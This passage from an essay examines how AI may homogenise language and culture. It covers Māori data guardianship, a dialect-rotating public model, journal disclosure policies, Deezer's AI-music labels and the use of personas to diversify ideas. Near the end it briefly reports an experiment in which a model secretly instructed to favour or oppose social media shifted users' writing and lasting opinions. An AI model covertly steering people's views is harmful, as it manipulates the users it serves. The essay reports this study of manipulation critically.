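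Te Hiku uses only material that people contributed with full consent and still own, The Spinoff reports. Its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Outside partners must also accept the licence, and every product must benefit Māori people, according to the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency.

Individual consent may not be enough, though. One of The Spinoff's interviewees objects to the idea that a person can own data, because information about a family or tribe belongs to many people. A grandmother who agrees to a recording may be telling other people's history as well as her own. Keegan, a researcher with a Māori text-to-speech model, is therefore discussing its future with the three tribes of its speaker, Katipa, instead of releasing it publicly. "Guardianship of this needs to sit with them," Keegan says in an article carried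 by Telkom University.

The speakers give their time, but someone else has to pay for the engineering. A government ministry has funded Te Hiku's Papa Reo project for seven years from 2020, and a Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing for Keegan's model, but neither arrangement is permanent. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, Papa Reo is also meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools while keeping control of their data. That would spread the cost of the software.

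Paying the speakers would be comparatively cheap. At an invented rate of $30 an hour, 300 hours of speech would cost $9,000. Text for a language model would cost far more. If people write 500 words an hour, a billion words would take two million hours and cost $60 million at the same rate, and base models learn from far more than a billion words. A community could more realistically fine-tune an existing open model on a few thousand examples. About 3,000 were enough to bring small models close to human variety on survey questions, though open-ended writing is harder.

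Te Hiku's software transcribes speech rather than generating text, so it affects variety indirectly, by making older speakers' phrasing available in writing. It could also do some harm if it replaced dialect forms with standard ones. Terms RNZ has published provide for a review of how well the tools handle dialect and names no longer in use, and prohibit any reuse of the recordings that the parties have not agreed to.

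If communities keep their data local, general chatbots will probably remain worse at te reo. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, thinks handing the data to large companies would do more harm, because its value would leave the community. A community can reasonably take that view, but controlling its data protects its own language and does little to make ChatGPT more varied.

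### A public model with a changing voice

Alvero and co-authors proposed a public model that would write like someone from a different place each day, starting with London on Monday and Miami on Tuesday and reaching Kentucky, El Paso and New Delhi by Friday. People would opt in. The model would periodically retrain on what users in randomly chosen places had typed, and those users could be paid. This would avoid the problem with a menu of dialects, which is that someone has to define each dialect first. The researchers hope that many small departures from the standard voice would weaken the belief that one dialect is neutral.

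The model should pick a voice at random for each conversation instead of following a daily timetable. If everyone gets the Miami voice on Tuesday, all the texts people write with the model that day have the same accent. With seven voices picked at random, two users would get the same one only about one time in seven, and the mix over a week would be the same.

Choosing places at random is also not entirely neutral, because someone has to decide how to weight them. If each place's chance is proportional to its population, a dialect with 0.1% of the speakers would come up in a daily draw about once every 1,000 days on average, or just under three years. Giving every place the same chance would help small dialects but give a village as much weight as London.

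The samples may also represent local speech poorly. A request like "fix this email" reveals very little about how people talk in Kentucky, and the people who volunteer may not be typical of their town. A single voice for Miami would also average out the differences between its residents, as a dialect menu does. Training on longer texts from paid volunteers would capture more of how people talk, and imitating one volunteer at a time would avoid the averaging, but in a small town the neighbours might recognise the writer.

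The ethical problems would remain even with good samples. The researchers recognise that such a model could appropriate people's language and reinforce stereotypes, and they propose consent and fair payment as safeguards. Payment doesn't settle whether a volunteer can agree on behalf of everyone else who speaks that way. It also doesn't prevent a situation where an office worker enjoys a colourful phrase while its native speakers lose job offers for using it. And if the model gets a tax rule wrong in a Kentucky accent, some users will think less of people from Kentucky. Leaving out the place name would reduce that risk, and the proposed effect doesn't depend on users knowing it.

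Companies that sell consistency have no obvious reason to build an AI with a changing voice, so a public funder would probably have to pay for it. People who want the standard variety would also need a way to turn the changes off. A trial could randomly assign consenting users to a changing voice or a standard one for six months, then ask them to judge the same advice written in several dialects. If the two groups gave similar judgments, the project would lose its main justification.

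### Disclosure rules and union contracts

Journals can require authors to disclose AI use with little effort. However, He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that AI use grew at much the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. They classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated the share of AI text in 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy, nearly always one that allowed AI but required disclosure.

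Few authors followed journals' rules on disclosing AI use. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023 that He and Bu could search in full, 76 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, but by then the estimated share of AI content was still about 40 times as high. About 70% of journals had a disclosure policy, and two thirds of the disclosures appeared in those journals. If they published a similar share of the papers, the policies did not increase disclosure.

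The comparison is limited because He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect published papers. Most journals also weren't trying to reduce AI use. Only 27 banned it, too few to study separately.

The results do not measure variety, but researchers could test the effect on variety directly. Nearly 800 more journals adopted disclosure rules between January and October 2025, so researchers could check whether abstracts in those journals became less alike than abstracts in similar journals that still had no rule.

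Disclosing AI use is riskiest for authors who write in a second language. AI use grew faster in non-English-speaking countries, where help with English is more useful, and authors there may fear that reviewers will mark them down for admitting it. He and Bu also warn that detection methods can misclassify the writing of non-native speakers as AI-generated. To encourage honest disclosure, journals could withhold disclosure statements from reviewers until they have made their recommendations.

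Prizes face a similar difficulty. Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, said that about 5% of her winning novel quoted ChatGPT word for word. The novel features a fictional chatbot, so a ban on AI text would have excluded a use that gave the book another voice.

Unions can bargain over pressure from employers to use AI, which disclosure doesn't address. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, Hollywood companies can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given is AI-generated. The union wanted to protect jobs and credit, and its members went on strike for 148 days to win the contract as a whole. The ban on required use is useful for variety because writers may still start from a blank page. But they can also choose to use AI if the company agrees, so they may still be tempted when a colleague works faster with it.

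### Labels and recommendations on a music service

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. In April it received about 75,000 a day, or 44% of new music. Deezer has labelled such music since June 2025 and keeps it out of recommendations and editorial playlists. Before the end of 2026, it also plans to add a switch that lets users remove AI music from their search results.

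AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning fake plays used to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) credits the company's measures for the low figure. That may be partly right, but there is no comparison group. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) found no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads, and described a survey in which attitudes to AI music had worsened. Perhaps most of these tracks would have had no audience even without Deezer's measures. Deezer could test this by letting AI tracks back into recommendations for a small, randomly chosen group of volunteers.

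The company has good reasons to act even without a law. Fake streams and mass uploads threaten the money it shares among musicians, and 45% of streaming users in a survey it commissioned wanted a filter. It also sells its detection technology. Its measures mostly hurt uploaders of AI music, along with any human musicians whose work the detector misjudges. If people upload 90,000 human-made tracks a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand (an invented rate), 90 of those tracks lose their recommendations daily.

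Under Deezer's rule a strange and original AI track disappears from recommendations, while a formulaic human one stays. Platforms that care about variety could instead act on similarity directly. One established method gives each candidate the score

$$\lambda \times \text{relevance} - (1-\lambda) \times \text{similarity to the closest item already shown}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much relevance counts. Suppose a news app uses $\lambda = 0.7$ and has already shown one article. A near-copy with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 scores about 0.35. A different article with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.43, so it goes next.

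This rule needs no AI detector, which is a large advantage for text because so much of it is partly human and partly AI. The platform gives up some relevance, and perhaps some clicks, in the hope that less bored readers will stay longer. At first, the rule changes only what readers see, but it may also change what people write once they notice that near-copies no longer get read.

### Working in groups

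A team that chooses among its own ideas benefits directly when they are varied, so it partly avoids the dilemma in which each writer gains from using an assistant but the group loses.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* compares several ways of dividing work between people and AI. Participants explained odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one, or wrote very short stories, and the researchers collected 50 answers for each task and method. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, the explanations were more varied than those of people working alone, but the stories were slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the answers, both the explanations and the stories were less varied.

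Who writes the final version matters too, so the common advice to think first and use AI afterwards is incomplete. A team could collect everyone's unaided ideas, ask an assistant for additions, and leave the writing to people, though this takes time. In the experiment, people who edited an AI draft saved effort. Those who wrote a draft for the AI to finish saved almost none, but raters preferred their results.

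Replacing the single assistant with five models and a range of *personas*, or invented characters for the model to play, preserved more variety in most settings. Variety was sometimes highest when only some people used AI, but the researchers simulated this by mixing answers from separate groups. In a real team, the people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with ten personas. The personas produced 300 plots, and the researchers measured how similar the plots were on a scale up to 100:

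| Plots compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same request, repeated without a persona | 91.0 |
| Same persona | 87.4 |
| Different personas | 82.9 |

People then wrote 97 stories, either alone or with access to one or five of these plots. Similarity to the group average was 90.6 for people who wrote alone, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five, and the differences were not statistically significant. The sample was small, but an increase as large as the 0.87 points Doshi and Hauser found for one idea looks unlikely given these results.

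Personas may not account for all of the added variety. The persona plots came from a newer model that wrote 31 in one go, and asking for a list can increase variety by itself. The most distinctive persona was Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy, and the least distinctive was Elena from North America. A team that relies on such characters may be getting its variety from caricature, and could instead ask a colleague who has lived in the Caribbean.

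*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) helps to explain when personas work. In its experiments, 830 ideas from a plain model covered 85 combinations of categories. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised the number to 152, and adding ordinary personas as well raised it to 240, more than people managed. But the ideas from each persona kept more closely to a single line of thought. Team members therefore need different personas, because giving everyone the same one could make their ideas even more alike.

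*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found more variety in product ideas with random personas, but people without AI still produced more varied ideas. An AI agent that repeatedly made its ideas bolder greatly reduced variety, so asking for boldness does not replace asking different questions. Letting people choose the problem worked better.

A more varied team also doesn't necessarily produce more novel ideas. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared teams made up entirely of GPT-4.1 agents. Teams with different personas scored lower for novelty than teams with none (0.480 against 0.541), higher for usefulness (0.585 against 0.534), and about the same for overall creativity.

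A firm needs little more than a few prompts, or subscriptions to several models, to do all this. But if a software company sold the same ten personas to every firm, each team might become more varied internally but more like the teams at other firms.

### Will culture correct itself?

People may grow tired of AI prose and stop writing like it without any new rules. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, defends a version of this view in Nature's September 2026 feature *Bland new world*. According to 刘's summary for a Chinese newspaper, *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (2026), globalisation has reduced variety by some broad measures, such as the number of languages, but new cultures keep appearing on a smaller scale. People want to be distinctive, and want it more when they fear being mistaken for a machine. Many now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

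To avoid AI phrasing, people first have to recognise it, and some can. Trott's *Language models and language change* describes an experiment in which nine people judged whether articles were written by humans or AI. The five who often used AI for writing were right 92.7% of the time. They looked for words such as "testament" and "crucial", and for constructions like "not only ... but also". The four with little experience were right 56.7% of the time, close to chance, but were still confident. The sample was tiny, though the gap between the groups was large.

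Attitudes to AI music have soured, which also fits Acerbi's view. Briefly's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression* summarises a Nature news story about writers who keep a distinctive style because they value authenticity over efficiency, and their choice fits Acerbi's view too.

However, listeners can't reject AI music if they don't recognize it. In Deezer's survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test. Design Observer (2026) quotes a researcher who expects people to get used to bland images and care less about them. Frequent users could become irritated by the sameness while everyone else gets used to it.

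Avoiding certain words doesn't restore variety of ideas either. A writer can delete "crucial" from an essay and leave the model's argument untouched. 刘 describes an experiment in which a model had secret instructions to favour or oppose social media. Its suggestions changed what people wrote, and their opinions still showed its influence weeks later. If everyone avoids the same fifty words, those words also disappear from writing, and developers can train the next model to avoid them too.

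Researchers could test for self-correction by tracking words and ideas separately. If "crucial" became rarer but essays kept making the same points, people would have learned to hide their use of the assistant while still relying on its ideas.

Self-correction also favours people who can sound unusual without being penalised. Unusual prose may win readers for a known novelist but lose a job applicant the interview. Someone taught at school that "not only ... but also" is good English may have to give it up to avoid suspicion, and non-native writers face that risk more than most.

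Small languages would gain least. When millions of English speakers tire of a phrase, some will invent another. A small language has far fewer people to do that, and a new subculture in English does not make up for that.
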